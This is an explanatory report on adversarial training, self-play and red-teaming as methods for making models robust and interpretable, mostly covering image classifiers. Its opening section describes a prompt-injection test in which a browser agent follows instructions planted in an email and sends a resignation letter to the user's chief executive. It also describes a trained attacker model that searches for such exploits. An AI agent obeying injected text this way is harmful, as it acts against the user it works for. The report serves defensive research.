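# Adversarial self-play and red-teaming as training methods for robust and explainable AI

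## What training against an opponent means

Adversarial training, self-play and red-teaming are related ways of improving a machine-learning model by setting an opponent against it. The opponent looks for situations in which the model fails, and developers train the model on what the opponent finds. In more ambitious versions, the opponent then adapts to the improved model and looks again. Researchers first tried these methods on image classifiers and board-game programs, and later on language models. Companies now use them to harden AI agents, which are programs that act for a user with tools such as a browser or a mailbox.

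### Attacker, defender and judge

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's tests of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The inbox contains an attacker's email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent finds the email while doing this task, treats the instructions as authoritative and sends the letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

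The attack came from another language model, which OpenAI had trained to find such exploits. That model writes a piece of text and sends it to a simulator, which plays out what the agent would do on reading it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises its text and tries again several times before producing a final version. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against these attacks, giving priority to the ones on which the current agent fails. OpenAI released one of these retrained versions to all Atlas users.

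Nearly all work on this subject involves three roles. The defender is the model being trained to withstand attacks. The attacker, a person or a model, searches for inputs on which the defender fails (papers also call the attacker the challenger or the red team). The judge, a program, model or person, decides whether an attack succeeded, and its decisions set the rewards.

In the resignation case, a few lines of code could serve as the judge, because they would only have to check whether the letter left the mailbox. It is harder to decide whether a reply is offensive or a set of instructions dangerous, so developers usually leave that to a person or another model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the true standard of harm it stands in for, and warn that the stand-in is often highly imperfect. They show that precision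 isn't enough with the example of a definition that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is exact but has nothing to do with safety. A bad judge makes a test result wrong, but in training it also causes the attacker to be rewarded for "successes" that harm nobody, while the defender keeps every fault the judge misses.

### Some terms

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an attacker of this kind, and often the defender too. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the basic scheme. The learner observes a situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward, which indicates how good the action was, but it isn't shown what the right action would have been. The reward may arrive only after a long series of actions, so the algorithm has to determine which of them contributed to it. Reinforcement learning therefore suits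 attacks on agents, since an injected email may have to steer the agent through dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it worked.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse, such as making a virus spread more easily. A prompt injection is text that makes a model obey instructions from someone without the authority to give them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces prompt injection to applications joining untrusted text onto a prompt written by a more trusted party. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper on a later OpenAI attacker, divides injections into direct ones, which the user types to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones, like the resignation email, which sit in web pages,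 documents or tool outputs.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences. A jailbreak is a request for something the model should not provide, so the defender can learn to recognise the content. But resigning by email is an ordinary thing to do, and the only thing wrong with the planted instruction is who gave it. A defender against prompt injection therefore has to track where each instruction came from and how much authority that source has.

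Attack success rate is the standard score, and it has at least two meanings. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Wallace and colleagues use the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. An attacker that makes 100 attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds once on each scores 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses both kinds of figure. It counts scenarios when it compares the attacker with human red-teamers (84% against 13%), and averages over attempts when it tracks how successive defenders have improved.

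### Three methods that people run together

In the original form of adversarial training, the opponent is a search for inputs that cause errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained an image classifier with this method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For each training image, their algorithm computes the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error. It shifts the image slightly in that direction and trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. The search has no memory and doesn't improve over time, but its attacks still adapt to the classifier because the algorithm recomputes them from the classifier's current state at every step.

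In self-play, the opponent is itself a learning agent. Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, started from random play and used a single neural network to choose the moves for both sides, so whenever the network improved, its opponent improved by the same amount. The opponent can also be a past version of the agent, or a separate model that trains alongside it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the single-network design to language models. One model writes adversarial prompts and answers them, while another model acts as judge. Unlike a gradient search, this sort of opponent can develop strategies. But a copy of the defender may share the defender's blind spots, and then nothing in particular would lead it to probe them.

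Red-teaming is a kind of testing. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. When they trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, the rate rose above 40% in the most aggressive setting. The question-writer learned, but the chatbot did not change, so the experiment did not make it more robust. Red-teaming makes a model more robust only if developers then train the model on the failures they found.

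The methods overlap, as the Atlas work shows. Looking for exploits in the browser agent is red-teaming. Retraining the agent on those exploits is adversarial training in the broad sense, meaning training on inputs chosen to make a model fail. If the company then retrains the attacker against the new agent and keeps repeating the cycle, the process comes close to a slow form of self-play. GPT-Red trains attacker and defenders at the same time, so it counts as red-teaming, adversarial training and self-play. TD-Gammon is only self-play, because its opponent played to win at backgammon and any weakness it exposed was a by-product.

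### Zero-sum games and Nash equilibrium

Much of the theory behind these methods treats attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner of a round scores +1 and the loser −1, and both score 0 for a draw.

Suppose a player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can throw paper every round. Paper beats rock in half the rounds, draws with paper in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, for an average gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round. An opponent can exploit any other uneven mix of moves in a similar way.

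Now suppose the player chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability. Against an opponent who throws rock, the player wins a third of the rounds (with paper), loses a third (with scissors) and draws the rest, for an average score of 0. The average is also 0 against paper and scissors, and therefore against any mixture of the three. No opponent can do better than break even, including one who knows the player's strategy. If both players use this strategy, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and a pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

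In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. It breaks even on average against any opponent, but does no better against a weak one who throws rock every time. For security, this guarantee matters more than exploiting weak opponents, because a defender with the same property would be sure of a minimum result against every attack the game allows.

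Two learners that each train only against the other's latest strategy can cycle indefinitely. In rock-paper-scissors, if one plays rock, the other learns paper, the first then learns scissors, the second learns rock, and so on. Every update beats the opponent it was trained on, but after a thousand updates both players are as easy to exploit as they were at the start. This is one reason to keep an agent's past versions among its opponents.

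How closely training matches a zero-sum game depends on the rewards. Liu and colleagues design their core game to be zero-sum. A judge scores each exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. Wallace and colleagues write that their rewards are "typically asymmetric". Their defender has to resist the attack and also finish its original task. If an Atlas-like agent ignored the resignation email but never wrote the out-of-office reply, neither side would get a reward. The second condition is needed because an agent that does nothing is very hard to attack. Liu and colleagues address the same problem within the zero-sum game by letting the attacker win if it provokes the defender into refusing a harmless request.

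### What "explainable" can mean

This report covers both robustness and explainability, or whether people can follow and check what a model does. "Explainable" refers to at least three different properties here.

A model may have readable internals, so that someone who inspects its weights or input gradients sees something meaningful, such as that a classifier's verdict of "dog" depends on the outline of the head. It may also give faithful explanations, so that the reason an agent gives for sending a resignation letter is the one that determined the action. Or its work may be checkable, meaning that a person or a weaker model can confirm that each step is right.

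Being able to check a system's work is different from knowing how the system produced it. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author thought of it, so a network with unreadable weights can still produce checkable work. A trading program, on the other hand, might report truthfully that it bought a share because of a pattern across ten thousand prices. The report would be faithful, but nobody could tell from it whether the purchase was sensible.

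An opponent may help with one of these properties and harm another, depending on what it attacks and what the judge rewards. Training against an opponent that alters pixels penalises a classifier for relying on patterns too faint for people to see, which could plausibly make its internals more readable. It can't improve the classifier's stated reasons, because an image classifier doesn't give any. In Liu and colleagues' game, both players write a private chain of thought before answering, and the judge scores only the public part. The players get a small reward for keeping to the format, but no reward depends on whether the private reasoning is true or easy to follow. A defender rewarded for convincing a judge with an explanation may simply learn to be convincing, which could make its explanations less faithful.

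### Origins

Self-play came first. By the early 1990s TD-Gammon had taught itself to play backgammon close to the level of the best humans, and it lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by only one point. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Work on adversarial inputs began separately, in image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small to see could make a network label ordinary pictures as ostriches. They named such inputs "adversarial examples" and first tried to fix the problem by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of them into the training data. In 2022 Perez and colleagues experimented with using language models as the attackers. In *Red Teaming Language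 Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 red-team attacks for others to learn from.

### Two claims to test

The case for training against an opponent rests on two claims, and Goodfellow and colleagues offered early evidence for both in 2014.

One claim is that co-adaptation makes models robust. Wallace and colleagues say that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The argument is that an opponent that keeps changing its attacks prevents this overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut their classifier's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large drop, but they measured it with the same kind of attack they had used in training, and when the retrained classifier did get an example wrong, its average confidence was still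 81.4%. The worry is that two players who train together get good at beating each other but remain vulnerable to an unfamiliar opponent with a different style.

The other claim is that the same pressure makes models explainable. Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a network that reads handwritten digits and, judging from pictures of its weights, found them "significantly more localized and interpretable". *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites four papers in support of a similar effect on gradients, which are otherwise often hard to interpret. This evidence is about how readable a model's internals are. Testing whether an opponent can also make an agent report its real reasons, or produce work that someone else can check, needs separate experiments.

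## Adversarial training against worst-case inputs

The longest-running research on whether training against an attacker makes a model robust is on image classifiers. It is easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier succeeded, because this only requires comparing the classifier's answer with the label in the dataset. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has altered them.

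### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a classifier's average loss small. (The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted change to the image could cause:

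minimise over θ:  E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an image, y is its label, and δ is a change to the image. S is the set of permitted changes, L is the loss, and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by choosing δ, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing θ. The game is zero-sum because the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the defender tries to lower.

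The developer has to choose S, the set of changes the attacker may make. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel value by up to a small amount ε, which is called an ℓ∞ limit. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The main alternative, an ℓ2 limit, caps the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot if it leaves the rest alone. With a different S, the same objective applies to text or to a model's internal activations.

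The objective is attractive because a low enough inner maximum for an image guarantees that no permitted change to that image fools the classifier, including changes nobody has thought of. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training has to rely on an approximate search.

### One training step

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from optimisation, where one usually goes down. Here the search climbs the loss.) It starts at a random point within the permitted range around the image and repeats one update:

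δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to the image), to between −ε and +ε )

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The "projection" then clips any pixel that has left the permitted range back into it. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 when training on CIFAR-10.

The attacker may move a pixel with value 120 anywhere between 112 and 128. The random start might put it at 117. If a brighter pixel raises the loss throughout, the first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, so clipping returns it to 128, where it stays. Each step also updates the other 3,071 values in the image in the same way, and a value can reverse direction if its gradient changes sign.

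The algorithm then computes how the loss on the altered image depends on the weights and changes the weights to lower that loss. The next time the original image comes up, the search starts from a new random point and uses the updated classifier.

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although new weights may make a different alteration the worst one. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the input that maximises it. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

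A bigger worry is that PGD might miss much worse inputs. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The result is good evidence about gradient searches, but it can't rule out isolated high-loss inputs that such searches seldom reach.

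### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the worst-case change to an input has a formula, so no search is needed. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. Its margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct.

Adding δ to the input adds y(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ) to the margin. The attacker wants this as low as possible and can choose each δᵢ separately, between −ε and +ε. The best choice is to push every coordinate the full distance against the label, δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ), and each coordinate then costs the defender ε|wᵢ|. So

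worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The loss of margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large even if every weight is tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, and ε is 8/255 (about 0.031), then changing one value can move the margin by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them can move it by 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, they would mostly cancel, and the margin would typically shift by about 0.017. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe the same contrast in deep networks, which usually tolerate a lot of random noise but fail on tiny changes chosen by an attacker.

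The formula also shows that, under adversarial training, a weight in a linear model is useful only if it adds more to the margin than the attacker can subtract through it. A feature whose average link to the label is weaker than ε does not meet this condition, even if it is useful on ordinary data.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which adversarial training reduces accuracy. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and an average slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

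If a hundred independent, normally distributed features each have a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, any one of them predicts the label only about 62% of the time. Their average has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√100 = 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.87% of the time.

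Suppose the attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. The averaging classifier has a hundred weights of 1/100, whose absolute values sum to 1, so by the formula above its margin drops by the full 0.6. The average then has a mean 0.3 on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy, because a shift of 0.6 moves +1 to 0.4 at worst, which is still positive.

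No combination of the features avoids the problem. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the other label. An attacked example with a correct strong feature is therefore indistinguishable from an ordinary example of the other label whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must treat the two alike, so it is right about one exactly as often as it is wrong about the other. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked data, and the second makes up 5% of ordinary data. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy the classifier gives up can therefore add at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this limit. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

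They also prove that the training method determines whether the classifier is robust. When the weak features are slightly stronger (a mean of at least 0.4 if there are a hundred), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

More data doesn't help in this task, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the data distribution. Real photographs may not have this conflict. People seem to recognise them both accurately and robustly, which suggests that features with both properties exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that classifiers may still get some of their accuracy from brittle features and would lose that accuracy under adversarial training. They also found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially of handwritten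 digits, but this benefit disappeared as the dataset grew.

### Results since 2017

On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against attacks using a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Network size also mattered a great deal. Very small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training failed to learn them with PGD training and gave the same answer for every image.

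Most later figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its documentation lists a 2019 CIFAR-10 model, trained with extra unlabelled images, at 59.53% accuracy under these attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives his figures for the most robust model on each benchmark, and the last column gives the average over every robust model on that benchmark.

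| Benchmark and permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average accuracy cost, similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 change of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each value by 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
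| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes), each value by 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary one (6.4% against 0.5%). Differences in architecture account for part of that gap. The last column is meant to correct for them, but Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for about half the models. With exact matches only, the average drop in accuracy ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points.

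The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard understates the best results on ImageNet. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, a 2025 conference paper, reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using larger models and more artificial images. Results on CIFAR-10 have improved much less. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters...*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with a filter that preserves edges. Combined with adversarial training, this gave 74.32% robust accuracy, or 73.00% against an attack that accounts for the randomness, and 90.12% accuracy on unaltered images. The gain is in efficiency, since training took about 35% of the computation used for the 73.71% model.

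Some researchers try to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy caused by adversarial training, but their gains are small. *Generalist++* (2025) raised ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 64.02% to 65.48% with a mid-sized network, and robust accuracy by 0.92 points. *Robust Alignment* (2026) includes in its comparison a 2023 method that gets 81.90% ordinary and 49.40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. This is fairly close to Mądry and colleagues' 2017 result, which suggests that much of the progress since then has come from larger networks and more data.

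### What more data and computing power can buy

Each step of adversarial training needs several extra passes through the network to find the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. Their best CIFAR-10 model also needed 300 million distinct images from a generative model, while the original training set has 50,000.

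To see how far this approach could go, they trained hundreds of models and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect artificial images it reduces to

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the model and the dataset grow, but E stays. On their estimate it corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The forecast stretches far beyond the data and assumes that methods don't improve, so the date means little. It does make scale alone an implausible answer.

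Part of this ceiling may come from how the benchmark scores invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that the attack had made their best model misclassify, and had three members of their team and GPT-4 label them. The team classed 727 as invalid because the attack had left no clear object in the picture or had made it look like something else. One "horse" no longer looked like a horse to people either, yet the benchmark counts any other answer as a failure. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Assuming people would correctly label every image the model did, their average would be 90.46% on the full set and 96.46% on the valid images. Three raters from one laboratory are weak evidence for a human ceiling, but the remaining 17-point gap between people and the model is too wide for mislabelled images to explain.

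Larger-scale training has done more to reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP adversarially from the start on web-scale data. CLIP is a type of model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify pictures without training on the benchmark's own labels. Earlier teams had briefly trained finished CLIP models adversarially on ImageNet. One such model scored 74.9% on ImageNet and 42.5% under attack, but its score on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, was 19.8%, compared with 70.8% for the original model. Wang and colleagues' model scored 74.8% on ImageNet and 60.0% under attack, while an OpenAI CLIP model scored 76.6% and 0%.

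They say their model loses little or no ordinary performance. That holds for ImageNet, and the model beat OpenAI's original CLIP at retrieving images from captions. But it scored 46.1% on ImageNet-A, far below the original CLIP, though about level with a non-robust model from another group (46.5%). The models differ in size and training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

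### Overfitting to the training attack

A defender can also learn patterns specific to the attack it trains on. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that some adversarially trained models classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called "label leaking". The attack uses the true label to choose the direction in which to change each pixel, so the altered image contains information about the label, which the models had learned to use.

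Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained with a single large gradient step. The networks fitted those attacks but had no robustness to PGD. This is another reason to be cautious about Goodfellow and colleagues' early result, which also relied on a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues addressed the problem with a stronger search, using PGD with random starts to produce more varied alterations that are harder to memorise.

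PGD training has a different overfitting problem. Ordinary deep networks can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images. In adversarial training, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the loss on attacked test images starts to rise after a certain point, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. Stopping earlier cut the error on attacked CIFAR-10 test images from 31.1% to 28.4% under an ℓ2 limit. With early stopping, the 2017 PGD method matched the best methods of 2020, so some of the apparent progress between them may have had little to do with the new algorithms. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* also reports overfitting on the larger ImageNet dataset.

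### Changes outside the permitted set

The guarantee covers only changes in S. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, fell sharply when the attacker went slightly beyond 0.3. Other kinds of change can do damage at any size. Rotating a photograph slightly may alter the pixels along every edge by far more than 8 levels, although people would still see the same picture.

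Robustness to one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to another. Stalder and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Tramèr and Boneh for this, and the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues shows how it can happen. Suppose a new attacker may change only one feature, but by as much as 2. The classifier that relies on the strong feature alone, which resisted the first attacker, drops from 95% accuracy to 0% because the new attacker can turn that feature from +1 to −1. The averaging classifier, which failed against the first attacker, stays at 99.7% because changing one of a hundred weak features moves the average by only 0.02.

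Putting both kinds of change into S and training on whichever raises the loss more also fails in this task. An example of one label after the first attack can look just like an example of the other label after the second, so no classifier does much better than random guessing against an attacker who can use either.

Results may be better on real images. Singh, Croce and Hein found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that small changes to a network's first layers and training recipe improved robustness to the type of attack used in training, and improved it even more against other types. Results were less encouraging in the broadest test so far, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues described in the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026). It tests 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Average robustness across attack types has improved, but in the worst case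 the models did worse than random guessing. Dai and colleagues have since worked on defenses that adapt to new attack types over time, in experiments with more than 100 combinations of attacks. *Auto-ART* still lists worst-case robustness to many attack types first among its research gaps.

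## Whether adversarially trained models are easier to explain

Adversarial training also changes how an image classifier's input gradients look. Displayed as a picture, an ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise, while an adversarially trained classifier's gradient tends to trace the object, so a photograph of a dog gives something like a rough sketch of the dog. Tsipras and colleagues described this in 2018 as an unexpected benefit of robustness. It is the main evidence that adversarial training makes a model's internals readable, but a picture that looks sensible to people may still misdescribe the model.

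### From gradient to saliency map

A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The input gradient of the "dog" score has one number for each value in the image, which is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. Adding the numbers for the three colours at each pixel and displaying the totals as a picture produces a saliency map. The score is most sensitive to the pixels that stand out.

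In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) made saliency maps from the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of all the class scores. PGD follows the same gradient, so these maps roughly show how the attack would change the input. If a map looks like noise, then a noise-like change to the input is the most efficient way to change the classifier's answer.

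Many researchers have treated the noise in saliency maps as a defect of the map and tried to smooth it away. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) object that smoothing may hide the fact that the model is very sensitive to background pixels. In their view, the noisy map could be accurate and the model itself flawed, so the remedy is to change the model.

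### Robustness and alignment in a linear classifier

For the simplest classifiers, robustness and the gradient's resemblance to the image are the same quantity, as Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Take a linear classifier that answers with the sign of w·x, where x is the image and w is the list of weights. Its gradient is w for every image. Its robustness at x is the length of the smallest change that flips the answer, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. (Length here means the ℓ2 measure.)

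Adding a change δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along w has the largest effect, equal to the length of δ times the length of w. To bring the score from w·x to zero, an attacker therefore needs a change of length

distance = |w·x| / ‖w‖

Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an image x and a gradient g as |x·g| / ‖g‖. For this classifier, g is w, so alignment equals distance. For an image of a given length, both are greatest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image or its negative.

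Suppose an image has two pixels with values 4 and 3, so its length is 5. A linear classifier, whose gradient is its weights, gives the image a score of 25 if the weights are (4, 3), and the distance to the boundary is 25/5 = 5. A classifier with weights (4, −3) gives it a score of 16 − 9 = 7, and the distance is 7/5 = 1.4. Both scores are positive, so the two classifiers give the same answer. But the second classifier's gradient looks less like the image, and a change less than a third as large would flip its answer.

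The equality already fails if the classifier adds a constant b to its score, because the distance can then exceed the alignment by up to |b|/‖w‖. Deep networks add constants at every layer. They also have several classes, so the nearest boundary depends on the difference between two scores, while the usual map shows the gradient of only one. For such networks, Etmann and colleagues proved only that the distance, estimated by treating the network as linear around the image, is at most the alignment plus error terms. A very robust network might therefore have large error terms rather than high alignment.

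To see which happens in practice, they trained networks of varying robustness on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, penalising large gradients instead of using an attacker. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on digits. Across individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. The theory can therefore help explain why robust networks have clearer maps on average, but a clear map for a particular photograph doesn't indicate that the network's answer is hard to change.

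Alignment also measures interpretability imperfectly. Black pixels have the value zero, so whatever the map shows there adds nothing to x·g, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke to tell a 3 from an 8. A map that copied the input image would have the highest possible alignment but explain nothing about the decision.

### Robust and non-robust features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential account of what a robust network learns differently, something this geometry doesn't show. Elimadi (2026) summarises it in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* In their account, classifiers depend partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but stop doing so after a small perturbation. Robust features still predict the label after the perturbation.

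In one experiment, the team trained networks on deliberately mislabelled images. They perturbed each image towards a wrong class and labelled it as that class, so a picture that people would still call a dog might carry a faint perturbation towards "cat" and the label "cat". The networks still classified unaltered images correctly, which suggests that the faint patterns contain real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this experiment among the facts a theory has to explain.

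In the artificial task from the previous section, the ordinary classifier averaged the hundred weak features, so its saliency map would be a uniform faint grey. The robust classifier's map would show a single bright spot at the strong feature. On this account, adversarial training makes maps readable by removing the model's dependence on patterns that people can't see. Because those patterns also helped on ordinary data, the same change would lower accuracy.

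### Gradients near the image manifold

Kim and colleagues describe the change geometrically. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic images occupy a thin region called the image manifold. An attack that stays near the manifold moves the image towards a realistic picture of another class, so people can recognise what changed, whereas an attack that leaves it looks like added noise.

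Kim and colleagues measured how far attacked images lie from the manifold of realistic images. For each of three datasets, they trained a generative model to compress and reconstruct realistic images, then took the gap between an image and its reconstruction as the image's distance from the manifold. On all three datasets, attacks on adversarially trained classifiers produced images closer to the manifold than attacks on ordinary classifiers did. Training with stronger attacks brought the images closer still.

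Kim and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in directions along which real images hardly vary. In ordinary training, reacting strongly to such a direction barely raises a classifier's loss, because the training images differ so little along it. The decision boundary can then tilt until it runs close to the data, so that a small step in an unrealistic direction crosses it. An attacker exploits this tilt, so adversarial training should remove it. They tried this with two long, thin clouds of points in two dimensions. Ordinary training gave a tilted boundary, and adversarial training straightened it, more so with a stronger attacker. This makes the idea plausible, but they left testing it on real images to later work.

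### Penalising the gradient directly

If large, erratic gradients cause both problems, a developer could try to reduce them without an attacker. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks to minimise

loss + λ · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the image‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. For comparison they trained other networks in the ordinary way, with single-step adversarial training, and with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities produced by an earlier copy of itself.

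When the attacks were built against other networks, adversarial training sometimes did slightly better than the penalty up to the perturbation size used in training, and the penalty generally did better at larger sizes. Attacks built directly against the penalised networks still seemed to work, but often by turning one digit into a believable picture of another.

To check this impression, Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 30 attacked images to each of 11 people and asked which answer a reasonable classifier would most likely give. All the networks had given a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. For handwritten digits, people named that wrong answer for 16.4% of the images used against penalised networks, 2.0% of those used against ordinary networks and none of those used against distilled ones. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. People also found the penalised networks'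 mistakes unreasonable less often than the ordinary networks' mistakes, but with so few participants these differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

In effect, the participants were predicting the networks' outputs, and they were best at predicting those of the penalised networks. But they saw no saliency maps. The study therefore measures how well a network's mistakes match human perception, not whether an explanation helps people anticipate those mistakes.

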